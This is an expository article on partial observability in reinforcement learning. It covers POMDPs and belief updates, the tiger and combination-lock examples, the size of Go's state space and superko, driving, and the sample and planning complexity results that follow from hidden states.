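# Partial observability in deep reinforcement learning: large state spaces, hidden states and attacks on neural perception

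## States, observations and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns from rewards which actions to take. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Much of the theory assumes that the situations an agent may face can be written out as a finite list, and that the agent always knows which one it is in. A program that plays Go sees the whole board, but Go has far too many positions to go through one by one. The situations a self-driving car may face cannot be listed, and the car cannot see a cyclist behind a lorry. Partial observability means that an agent has to act on incomplete or unreliable information about its situation, as the car does. Neural networks help in both cases, because they generalise from situations met in training to similar ones and can turn camera images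 into information a controller can use. They also make the agent vulnerable to attack, because someone who can change the network's input may be able to change what the agent does.

### When the agent sees the state

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, which means everything about the situation that matters for predicting what happens next, given the agent's actions. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the model as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

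- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s'.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the states. Once the current state and action are known, earlier states and actions add nothing to the prediction of the next state:

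Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The Markov property mostly restricts what counts as a state. A ball's position alone does not predict where the ball will be next, so the state must also include its velocity. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that assuming this property loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state until it holds.

A policy is the rule that picks the action, here a function from states to actions. A good policy earns a high return, the sum of rewards over time, and the usual version discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

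G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the total of an endless series of rewards finite. Santana (2025) shows in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at any given step.

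If S and A are finite and the model is known, a computer can find an optimal policy. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ' T(s, a, s') V(s') ]

Value iteration starts from any guess at V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to every state until the values settle. If no state's value changed by more than ε in the last sweep, acting greedily on the resulting values falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), whatever state the agent starts in. Both the method and this bound depend on visiting every state.

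Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values, which has one entry for each state or state-action pair, with a neural network trained to take a description of the state and output either values or an action. All states share the network's fixed number of adjustable parameters, so a correction made in one state also shifts the output in others. This sharing lets the agent handle states it has never encountered, but it also means that some theoretical results for tables no longer hold. Murphy notes that Q-learning, a standard way of learning the values of actions from experience, may diverge when an approximation replaces the table. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists among the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence results for tables carry over to neural networks.

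### When the agent sees only observations

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent does not observe the state directly. At each step, the agent receives an observation o from a set Ω, and an observation function Z(o|s) gives the probability of receiving o when the state is s. The full tuple is (S, A, T, R, Ω, Z). Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the last action as well, which matters when some actions, such as looking or listening, are more informative than others. The definition has hardly changed since. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) uses the same tuple and adds a starting distribution b₀ over states. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every observation reveals the state.

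Textbooks on deep reinforcement learning often don't clearly distinguish states from observations. Bista uses the letter s for "a state or observation", and Santana allows the raw pixels of a video game to count as a state. This is harmless when the screen shows everything relevant, but otherwise the notation obscures that the agent is solving a harder problem than the one the equations describe.

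Much of the difficulty comes from different states that look alike. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) called this perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* and showed that it can stop standard learning algorithms from settling on the best policy. Their agent could attend to only a few objects at a time, so whether two states looked the same depended partly on where it was looking. Aliasing is not always a problem, but McCallum explains in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent relying only on its current percept goes wrong when two states look the same and require different actions.

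Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with the goal in square 3. The other three squares look identical. The agent chooses to move east or west, and it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If it runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. The agent should go east from square 2 and west from square 4, but a policy that responds only to the current observation has to treat the two squares alike.

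If the agent always goes east and starts in square 4, it pushes against the wall until a slip carries it west into the goal. This takes ten steps on average, compared with 1.1 if it had gone west. Tossing a coin at every step works better, taking 4 steps when averaged over the three possible starting squares, compared with about 4.5 for always going east. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that some randomness helps an agent without memory, then argue that acting really well requires memory.

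### Updating a belief

POMDP theory represents the agent's memory as a belief, a probability distribution b over the possible current states, given all observations and actions so far. When an agent with belief b takes action a and then receives observation o, it computes the new belief b' in two steps.

The first is a prediction. Before the observation arrives, the probability of having landed in s' is the sum, over all the states the agent might have been in, of the chance of being there times the chance of moving from there to s':

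Pr(s' | a, b) = Σₛ T(s, a, s') b(s)

The second is a correction by Bayes' rule, which weights each candidate state by how well it explains the observation:

b'(s') = Z(o|s') Σₛ T(s, a, s') b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the overall probability of receiving o. It is the same for every s', so its only job is to make the new probabilities add up to 1, and the rule is usually remembered without it:

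b'(s') ∝ Z(o|s') Σₛ T(s, a, s') b(s)

In the corridor, suppose the agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the look-alike squares and moves east. The prediction step gives 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for squares 1 to 4. If the agent does not see the goal, it cannot be in square 3, so setting that entry to 0 and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The two identical observations do not distinguish the look-alike squares, but combined with the moves they show that the agent is probably in square 4. Turning west would reach the goal with probability 0.68, and another step east with probability 0.22.

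### Why a POMDP is an MDP over beliefs

The agent can discard its record of past actions and observations and keep only the belief b. By the Markov property, the future does not depend on earlier events once the current state is given. The history therefore matters only for what it implies about the current state, and b already contains that. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. If two histories lead to the same belief, the agent should behave the same way from then on.

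A single best guess at the state is not enough, because it leaves out how certain the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure of its location and one that is 97% sure may have the same best guess, but the first might benefit from stopping to read a sign.

Since only the belief matters, it can be treated as the state of an MDP, which Kaelbling and colleagues build explicitly. This MDP has the same actions as the original problem. From belief b, action a leads to one new belief for each possible observation o, with probability Pr(o | a, b). The reward is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward looks strange, because the agent seems to earn it merely by believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the update uses a correct model of the world, so the beliefs are the true probabilities and the average is the reward the agent can expect. If the model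 is correct, an optimal policy for the MDP over beliefs is also optimal for the original POMDP.

Treating beliefs as states makes the number of states infinite, even when there are finitely many hidden states. With two hidden states, a belief is any number between 0 and 1, and with n hidden states, it takes n − 1 numbers to describe. Value iteration can therefore no longer update each state in turn. A modified form still works because, for any fixed number of remaining steps, the best value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief b, which a computer can store. Even so, Murphy calls solving the problem exactly "wildly intractable", and practical systems approximate the belief, often with a recurrent network that carries a learned summary from one step to the next.

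### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to show optimal behaviour when the state is hidden. According to a software manual on R-universe, a repository of packages for the statistical language R, the problem goes back to a 1994 paper by the same three researchers. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and a new round begins.

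Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left, so that b starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction remains. If the agent hears the tiger on the left,

b' = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second sound from the left raises the belief to (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5. Each sound multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85/0.15, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds from the left and the number from the right, not on their order.

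| Sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

The last column is 110b − 100. Listening always yields −1, so for an agent with one action left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only when b is above 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door is best only when b is below 0.1. Between these two values, listening is best. The best achievable value is therefore high when b is near 0 or 1, where the agent is nearly certain, and low in the middle.

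When the agent has more steps available, listening becomes worthwhile. It doesn't move the tiger or bring any positive reward itself, but it can take the agent from beliefs where opening either door has a negative expected reward to beliefs where opening one of them has a positive expected reward. For an infinite series of rounds with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent starting from b = 0.5 should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. This takes an average of about 2.7 sounds per round. After subtracting the penalties for listening, the agent's average reward is about +4 per round, compared with −45 for guessing blind.

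Stopping at a lead of two earns more per step than waiting for a lead of three, 1.08 against 0.98. A lead of three would be better in a single round, netting about 5.2, but the extra listening delays the next prize. How much evidence the agent should gather therefore depends on the stakes and on what else it could do with the time.

The lead needed before opening a door also depends on how accurate the agent's hearing is. When the hearing is right only 65% of the time, the optimal policy waits for a lead of five. If the accuracy has dropped to 65% but the agent's model is still set to 85%, the agent opens a door at a lead of two, with a calculated belief of 0.97 that the door is safe. The true probability is about 0.78, and opening the door loses about 15 on average.

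## Too many states, hidden states and misread states

The state space is the set of all situations that could arise, and an agent gets to know it by visiting one state after another in training. The state is the situation that holds now, and the agent learns about it from its observations. A common explanation of why Go or driving is hard for a learning agent, that it "cannot observe the full state space", confuses the state space with the state. An agent with perfect sensors may have visited almost none of the states it could face. In the tiger problem there are only two states, but the agent can't tell which one it is in. An agent that uses a neural network can also fail because the network misreads a camera image that shows the state clearly.

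### Telling the obstacles apart

The phrase can therefore mean any of the following:

- There are too many states if the agent cannot afford to visit every state, or to store a separate value for each. Whether this is so depends on the training budget as well as on the size of S.
- The state is hidden if the observations and actions so far leave more than one state possible, however well the agent reasons about them. The correct belief then puts positive probability on at least two states.
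- The state is misread if the agent's estimate of the state differs from the correct belief. The observations support a better conclusion than the one the agent arrives at.

Many policies use a single network to map pixels directly to actions, so they never output an estimate of the state. Misreading then shows up in behaviour, when the policy acts the same way in two states that call for different actions, even though the input is enough to tell them apart.

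Two thought experiments can help identify which obstacle caused a failure. In the first, the agent receives a complete and correct description of the current state at every step. If it still fails because it has no experience of states like this one, there are too many states for its training. If it now succeeds, the problem was in the observations or in how the agent used them. The second experiment distinguishes these two cases by giving the original sensor record to an ideal observer with unlimited time and a correct model of the world. The state is hidden if even this observer cannot determine it; otherwise, the agent misread its input.

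Nobody has an ideal observer, but a person or a second network can substitute for one. If a person finds the cyclist in the camera image, the image contained the cyclist. A failure to find the cyclist is inconclusive, because the image may still hold faint traces that a better observer would use.

Hidden and misread states need different remedies. More training on camera images can correct a misreading, but it can't reveal a cyclist who is behind a lorry. Handling that case requires another sensor, a memory of having seen the cyclist earlier, or enough caution to slow down.

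| Task and agent | Too many states? | Hidden state? | Can the agent misread the state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-tac-toe, exact board, table of values | no | no | no |
| Tic-tac-toe, network reading a photograph of the board | no | no | yes |
| Tiger problem, correct model of the agent's hearing | no | yes | no |
| Tiger problem, hearing worse than the model assumes | no | yes | yes |
| Go, full record of the game, search without a network | yes | no | no |
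| Go, full record of the game, neural network | yes | no | yes |
| Go, current stones only, neural network | yes | yes | yes |
| Driving, cameras and a neural network | yes | yes | yes |

Misreading can arise even in a game as small as tic-tac-toe when a network reads the board from a photograph. The game has 5,478 positions, few enough to list in a table. But a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^24,082 different values, and the network has to map all of them onto those 5,478 positions. Nobody can check every image, so a problem with few states can still have too many possible observations to go through.

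### Go has a visible board and too many positions

A Go board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white, which makes 3^361 or about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. Most of these are illegal. Adjacent stones of one colour form a string, and an empty point next to a string is one of its liberties. A player captures a string and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty, so *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts an arrangement as legal if every string has a liberty. On a 2×2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. Of the 24 illegal ones, 16 have a stone on every point, and the other eight have one empty point and a stone with opposing stones on both sides.

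About 1.2% of arrangements on the full Go board are legal. The encyclopedia entry *John Tromp* gives the exact number of legal arrangements, which is roughly 2.08 × 10^170.

Tromp and Farnebäck's program computed this number by filling the board point by point and keeping only a description of the boundary between the filled and empty parts: the colours along it, which stones still need a liberty, and which of those stones connect. Partly filled boards with the same boundary become legal with the same completions, so the program can treat them as one case. Going through the positions one by one would be impractical, since a 5×5 board already has more than 400 billion and a 6×6 board would take over 10,000 times longer. A board 19 points high has at most about 363 billion classes of boundary, which still required so much computation that the final count only came out in January 2016.

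This method handles a huge set of states without listing them all, by grouping states that are alike in the relevant respect and doing the work once for each group. Neural networks also treat many states alike, but without a proof that those states are alike in that respect.

### Why the stones are not the whole state

Go is a game of perfect information. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn explain that this means all players know all information about the play. That includes what happened earlier in the game, which the stones on the board don't show.

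Earlier boards matter because of a situation called ko. Suppose a black stone captures a single white stone, and White could then capture that black stone by playing where the white stone had been. The recapture would restore the previous board, and the players could repeat the two captures forever. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Superko rules are broader. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, while situational superko forbids it only if the player next to move would also be the same. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026), the Chinese rules as written and most computer Go use the positional form, and the American and New Zealand rules use the situational one.

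Under either rule, two games can reach the same arrangement of stones with the same player to move, but the same capture can be legal in one game and illegal in the other. If x is the arrangement of stones and the player to move, then x and the chosen move do not determine what comes next. The Markov property therefore fails for x, so x is not an MDP state.

This changes who wins and by how much. Kharma and Schintke solved small boards exactly under positional superko and found that Black wins a 4×7 board by 12 points with best play. Under a basic ko rule, Black wins the whole board, for 28 points. The history also makes solving much slower. A program usually saves work by storing the result for a position and reusing it when the position comes up again, but under superko the stored result may be wrong for the new history. On a 4×4 board, an older solver took 3.3 seconds with basic ko and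 1.1 hours with situational superko. Kharma and Schintke recovered most of the lost speed by proving when reuse is safe, which cut the search by a factor of about 6,000. Roughly, a stored proof that a player wins still holds unless the winner would have to repeat an earlier board, with some extra conditions on captures and on the loser's options.

Murphy points out that one can always restore the Markov property by enlarging the state. For Go under positional superko, it is enough to add the set of earlier boards and whether the last move was a pass. This removes the hidden part of the state but makes the state space larger. Leaving passes aside, a game under this rule is a path through the legal positions that never visits one twice, and Tromp and Farnebäck count 386,356,909,593 such games on the 2×2 board. There are fewer states than games, because the order of the earlier boards doesn't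 affect legality, but there are still far more states than the 57 legal positions.

A program that only has to play Go needs little memory to store the past boards. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. They stop each game after at most 722 moves, so a complete record is a short file. They note that Go is "not fully observable solely from the current stones", so they give the network the current board and the seven before it. This input doesn't show when a move illegally recreates an older board. The surrounding program therefore supplies the list of legal moves, and its lookahead search applies the exact rules. In *Vision Transformers for Computer Go*, Sagri, Cazenave and colleagues (2023) use only the current board and two earlier ones.

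A network can misjudge the board even when its input contains everything relevant. A reader's comment on the post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes positions in which Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, could not tell whether a large group was in atari (one liberty away from capture), although anyone can work this out by counting the liberties on the board.

### Driving has all three obstacles

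Go has a finite list of positions, at least in principle, but driving involves continuous quantities, which must be divided into bins before its states can be listed. *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz, Ben-Zrihem and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts with the simple case of a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The distance and the relative speed describe the situation. Dividing each into ten bins gives 100 states, few enough to handle with a table.

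The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each of d variables is divided into k bins, there are k^d combinations. Describing 20 road users by two position coordinates, a speed and a direction each takes 80 variables. With ten bins per variable, that gives 10^80 states, even without variables for the road, the traffic lights or the weather. A billion cars that each recorded ten states a second for a century would collect about 3 × 10^19 states.

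If it does not matter which road user is which, many of the combinations are the same situation in a different order, and dividing by the 20! possible orders leaves about 4 × 10^61. But halving the width of every bin multiplies the original total by 2^80, to about 10^104.

Ten bins are also far too few. If they cover 100 metres of road, a pedestrian one metre from the bumper and a pedestrian nine metres away fall into the same bin. An agent that sees only the bins has to treat these situations alike, although one of them may call for an emergency stop. This is aliasing, and the designer has caused it by keeping the list of states short, which hides part of the state. The Go example showed the same trade-off, because removing the hidden part of the state made the list longer.

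Other parts of the state are hidden whatever the designer does, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress the behaviour of other drivers. In the two-number example, the next distance depends on whether the driver ahead is about to brake, which can't be read from the current distance and relative speed. They grant that the process would be Markov in some richer description, such as the state of a traffic simulator, but say they either don't know that description or don't want to model it. They mention POMDPs as one way to deal with this, but instead use one network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They treat whatever the prediction misses, mostly the behaviour of other drivers, as a separate input and make no probabilistic assumptions about it. They then train a policy to cope with that input, even if an adversary chooses it within limits. In their experience, methods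 that learn action values rarely worked in driving without long training and careful reward design.

Occluded road users are a worse problem than hidden intentions in one respect, because the agent doesn't know which variables the state has. With the driver ahead, the agent knows the driver exists and just doesn't know what the driver intends. If a parked van blocks the view of the pavement, the agent doesn't know whether there is a child behind it.

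Finally, the perception module can misread what the sensors pick up, for instance by mistaking a cyclist in plain view for background, and an attacker may be able to cause such errors deliberately. If the only explanation in a collision report is that the car "did not see" the cyclist, readers can't tell which of these problems occurred.

### What a table would cost

An agent clearly cannot visit every state when the number of states is on the order of 10^170. Theory makes this more precise by giving the number of samples an agent needs if it treats every state separately. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers this for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. In the most favourable setting, the learner can choose any state and action, and a simulator returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. The learner therefore doesn't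 have to reach a state before trying an action there.

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. To find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible from every starting state, with high probability, the learner needs a number of samples of the order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound comes from a plain method. The learner samples each state-action pair N times, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and computes the best policy as if the estimates were correct. Apart from a logarithm, the resulting loss is at most about

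√( 1 / ((1 − γ)³ N) )

Setting this equal to ε gives N = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for each of the SA pairs. The factor 1 − γ appears because an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards can lose more, and errors in the estimated model have more steps to build up.

Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved this bound for estimating action values, and proved that no algorithm can improve on its order. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) showed that the same order of samples is enough to find a near-optimal policy. The lower bound concerns the worst case over all MDPs with S states and A actions. In the hardest of these, samples from one state provide no information about the others, so the learner has to sample them all.

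For tic-tac-toe, with 5,478 states, 9 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 billion samples, which a computer could handle. Go has 2.08 × 10^170 states and 362 actions, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The result of a game comes after many moves, so γ has to be closer to 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10^180 samples.

The formula fits Go imperfectly. It describes a single agent, so one has to fix the opponent's policy and treat it as part of the environment. A learner that knows the rules also doesn't need repeated samples to learn how a move changes the board. A table is still impractical, because trying every action once in every position takes 7.5 × 10^172 samples, and S leaves out the game histories that superko adds to the state.

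In its longest training run, AlphaGo Zero came across no more than about 2 in every 10^157 legal positions. It played 29 million games of at most 722 moves each, which gives at most 21 billion positions. It also ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and each simulation evaluated at most one new position, so the total was at most 3.4 × 10^13. After this training, it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had beaten top professionals 60–0.

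### Generalising instead of visiting

The lower bound doesn't contradict this success, because Go is not a worst-case MDP. Much of what can be learned from one position also applies to similar ones. A neural network can use this, and AlphaGo Zero does so in several ways.

The network takes the board as a 19×19 image and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its first layers process patches of 3×3 points and apply the same adjustable numbers to every patch, so training that improves the response to a pattern in one corner improves it everywhere on the board. Silver and colleagues also rotate and reflect the training positions, since the rules are the same in every orientation. During self-play, the program searches ahead from each position and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities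 closer to those of the search and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.

Sagri and colleagues report that a comparable network, with 20 blocks of 256 planes, has 23.6 million parameters. A table would need some 10^163 times as many entries. To test how well such networks handle new positions, they trained several on a million games that KataGo, another strong Go program, had played against itself, then tested them on 50,000 positions from games outside the training set. The best network picked the same move as KataGo 54% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for picking a point at random.

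The networks do generalise, but in Go they also get a lot of help from search. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search can correct many of the network's mistakes because the rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move. A driving agent has no exact rules for predicting what other people will do.

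The agent gives up the guarantee that comes with tables, which limits the loss from every starting state at once. A test like the one by Sagri and colleagues measures average performance on positions drawn from a particular source, in their case KataGo's games against itself. If a network handles all 50,000 test positions correctly, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.006% of positions from that source, but the test gives no limit for positions from elsewhere. Even if one drew the test positions evenly from all legal positions, the network could fail on 10^150 legal positions and the test would almost certainly include none of them.

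Theorists have proved guarantees for some agents that generalise. Steier (2026) surveys these results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and finds that most of them replace SA with a measure of the problem's complexity, so they no longer depend on the number of states. For example, if rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, the number of training episodes grows with d³. For 100 features, d³ is one million, which replaces the table's 7.5 × 10^172.

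These bounds apply only when the features are known in advance and the linear relation holds. Steier warns that applying them to the features inside an arbitrary deep network breaks these assumptions and "can produce misleading confidence". Results for richer classes of functions often rely on Bellman completeness, which requires, roughly, that applying one step of value iteration to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Steier says this can rarely be checked in practice. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on the methods behind AlphaGo, described a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning as "still future work".

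### Do most of these states matter?

One may object that these enormous numbers are irrelevant. Most legal Go positions are random arrangements of stones that two competent players would never produce, and an agent that plays well from the empty board doesn't need a good move in those positions.

Some problems with many states can be solved without covering all of them. Demaine and Hearn report that Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw from the starting position, while other positions remain unanalysed. Similarly, in the theoretical results that Steier surveys on learning from a fixed set of data, the data need to cover only the states that the target policy would visit.

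How much this saves depends on who chooses the states. To prove that a player can win, one needs only one good move whenever it is that player's turn, but an answer to every legal move by the opponent, including those that look pointless. If each side has 10 moves available at every turn, a game of 20 turns can go in 10^20 ways, but a proof has to cover only 10^10 of them because it can ignore all but one of the player's own moves at each turn.

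Self-play does not prepare a program for every legal move. AlphaGo Zero trained against itself, so it mostly met the replies it would have made, and states that never mattered in those games may matter against a different opponent. Silver and colleagues added random noise to its choice of moves so that it would sometimes try others. This widened the range of positions it met but fell far short of covering every legal move.

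Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for such states in a football video game, using TiZero, a strong policy already trained by other researchers. Samvelyan divided the pitch into 160 cells and grouped starting situations by the cell containing the ball. For each cell, a program repeatedly changed the starting situation and kept the versions in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference policy. The search found varied situations that TiZero handled badly, including some that involved the offside rule. This shows that a strong policy can have many weak spots outside the situations it usually meets, but because the program placed the players and the ball directly, it doesn't show that an opponent could create those situations in a match. In Go, trained opponents have steered strong programs into positions that the programs misjudge, using only legal moves.

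In driving, other road users, the weather and chance largely determine which states occur, and a rare state can lead to serious harm. If a dangerous situation arises on average once in ten million kilometres, a training set of one million kilometres has about a 90% chance of not containing it, while a fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year will encounter it about a hundred times a year.

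## Why hidden states make planning and learning hard

A problem with only two states can be extremely hard if the agent cannot see which one it is in. Hidden states make it harder both to plan, which means computing a good policy from a complete and correct model, and to learn, which means finding a good policy from experience without being given a model. Planning takes computing time, while learning also takes episodes, the separate runs in which the agent tries things out. Some problems are trivial to plan but nearly impossible to learn, while in others even an agent with a perfect model cannot work out what to do.

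### Planning with a known model

Planning takes little computation if the agent sees the state. If the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon (the number of steps in an episode) are all at most K, a planner can find an optimal policy in about K⁴ operations by working backwards from the last step (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). For K = 100, that is 100 million operations. The method is fast because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

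If the state is hidden, the best action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed. With A actions and O observations, there are (AO)^h possible histories after h steps. A policy for H steps is a tree. Its root is the first action, and each possible observation leads along its own branch to the next action. The tree has 1 + O + O² + … + O^(H−1) nodes, and any of the A actions can stand at each node, so the number of policies is

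A^(1 + O + O² + … + O^(H−1))

The tiger problem has three actions and two possible sounds. A ten-step policy tree has 1,023 nodes with a choice of three actions at each, so there are 3^1,023, or about 10^488, possible policies. If the agent could see the tiger, a policy would need to specify only 20 actions, one for each of the two states at each step.

Planning can be easy even when there are many possible policies. In the tiger problem, a planner can ignore most of the tree and track only how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in POMDPs over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A fast algorithm for this planning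 problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP. Nobody has ruled this out, but few researchers expect it. According to Dobson and colleagues, the result holds even if the transition probabilities never change over time and each state always produces the same observation.

A planner can avoid storing histories by treating beliefs as states, but there are infinitely many beliefs. It can limit itself to a grid of beliefs, such as those in which every probability is a multiple of 0.1. This grid has 11 points for two hidden states, 92,378 for ten, and about 4.3 × 10^13 for 100. Even the largest of these grids is too coarse to include the belief that all 100 states are equally likely, since each would have probability 0.01. Researchers call the growth in histories the curse of history and the growth in beliefs the curse of dimensionality.

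Accepting a slightly worse policy does not make planning easier in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best, unless some complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be equal. Restricting the search to simple policies helps only a little. Finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is still NP-hard, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding the best policy with a short description in NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

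Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether it has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. This holds whether the agent maximises discounted, undiscounted or average reward. Their proof builds on a result about probabilistic automata, which amount to POMDPs in which the agent observes nothing and a policy is a string of actions.

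For discounted rewards, a planner can still approximate the best value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the planner can stop there and solve a finite problem. This may not settle the original question if the best value is extremely close to the threshold. For undiscounted rewards, Madani and colleagues proved that even approximation is undecidable. A planner can still solve particular infinite-horizon problems exactly, as Kaelbling and colleagues did for the tiger problem.

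### A combination lock

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a combination lock. Suppose opening the lock takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from ten possibilities. The lock starts in a good state and stays there until the first wrong action, which puts it permanently in a bad state. The two states look identical until the end of the episode, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock is in the good state and 0 otherwise.

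Anyone who has the model can read the combination off it. A learner without the model must guess among 10^10 possible sequences, trying one per episode. If it never repeats a sequence, it needs 5 billion episodes for an even chance of opening the lock, or about 158 years at one episode per second. A failure rules out only the sequence just tried, because the reward is 0 whether the learner made one mistake or ten.

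The difficulty disappears if a light stays green for as long as the lock is in the good state, even though the lock's states, actions and rewards are unchanged. The learner can try first actions until one keeps the light green, repeat that action in every later episode, and move on to the next position. Finding the whole combination this way takes at most 91 episodes, and 46 on average.

The learner can find the combination even if the light shows the correct colour only 55% of the time. To test an action, it can enter the part of the combination it has already found, then try the action, repeat this for 1,000 episodes, and go by the colour it sees most often. It has at most 100 actions to test, so 100,000 episodes are enough to find the whole combination with a probability above 90%.

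### Observations that make learning feasible

Liu and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let Z be the matrix of the probabilities Z(o|s), with a row for each observation and a column for each state. A POMDP is α-weakly revealing if the smallest of the matrix's S singular values is at least α at every step, where α is above 0. This means that for any two probability distributions b and b' over states,

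‖Zb − Zb'‖₂ ≥ α ‖b − b'‖₂

Two different distributions over states therefore lead to different distributions over observations, and α limits how much of the difference can be lost. α is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 with the unreliable light and 0 without the light.

The condition rules out cases where a mix of states looks the same as another state, even if any two individual states look different. Suppose a lamp is always red in state 1, always green in state 2, and red or green with equal probability in state 3. Each state has its own pattern, but an agent that is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2 sees red or green with equal probability, just as it would in state 3. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

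Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes a learner needs in a weakly revealing POMDP is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the horizon and 1/α. Their algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It picks the model with the highest predicted reward from this set, follows that model's best policy for an episode, and adds the result to the data. If the prediction was wrong, the new data are evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues also prove that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable.

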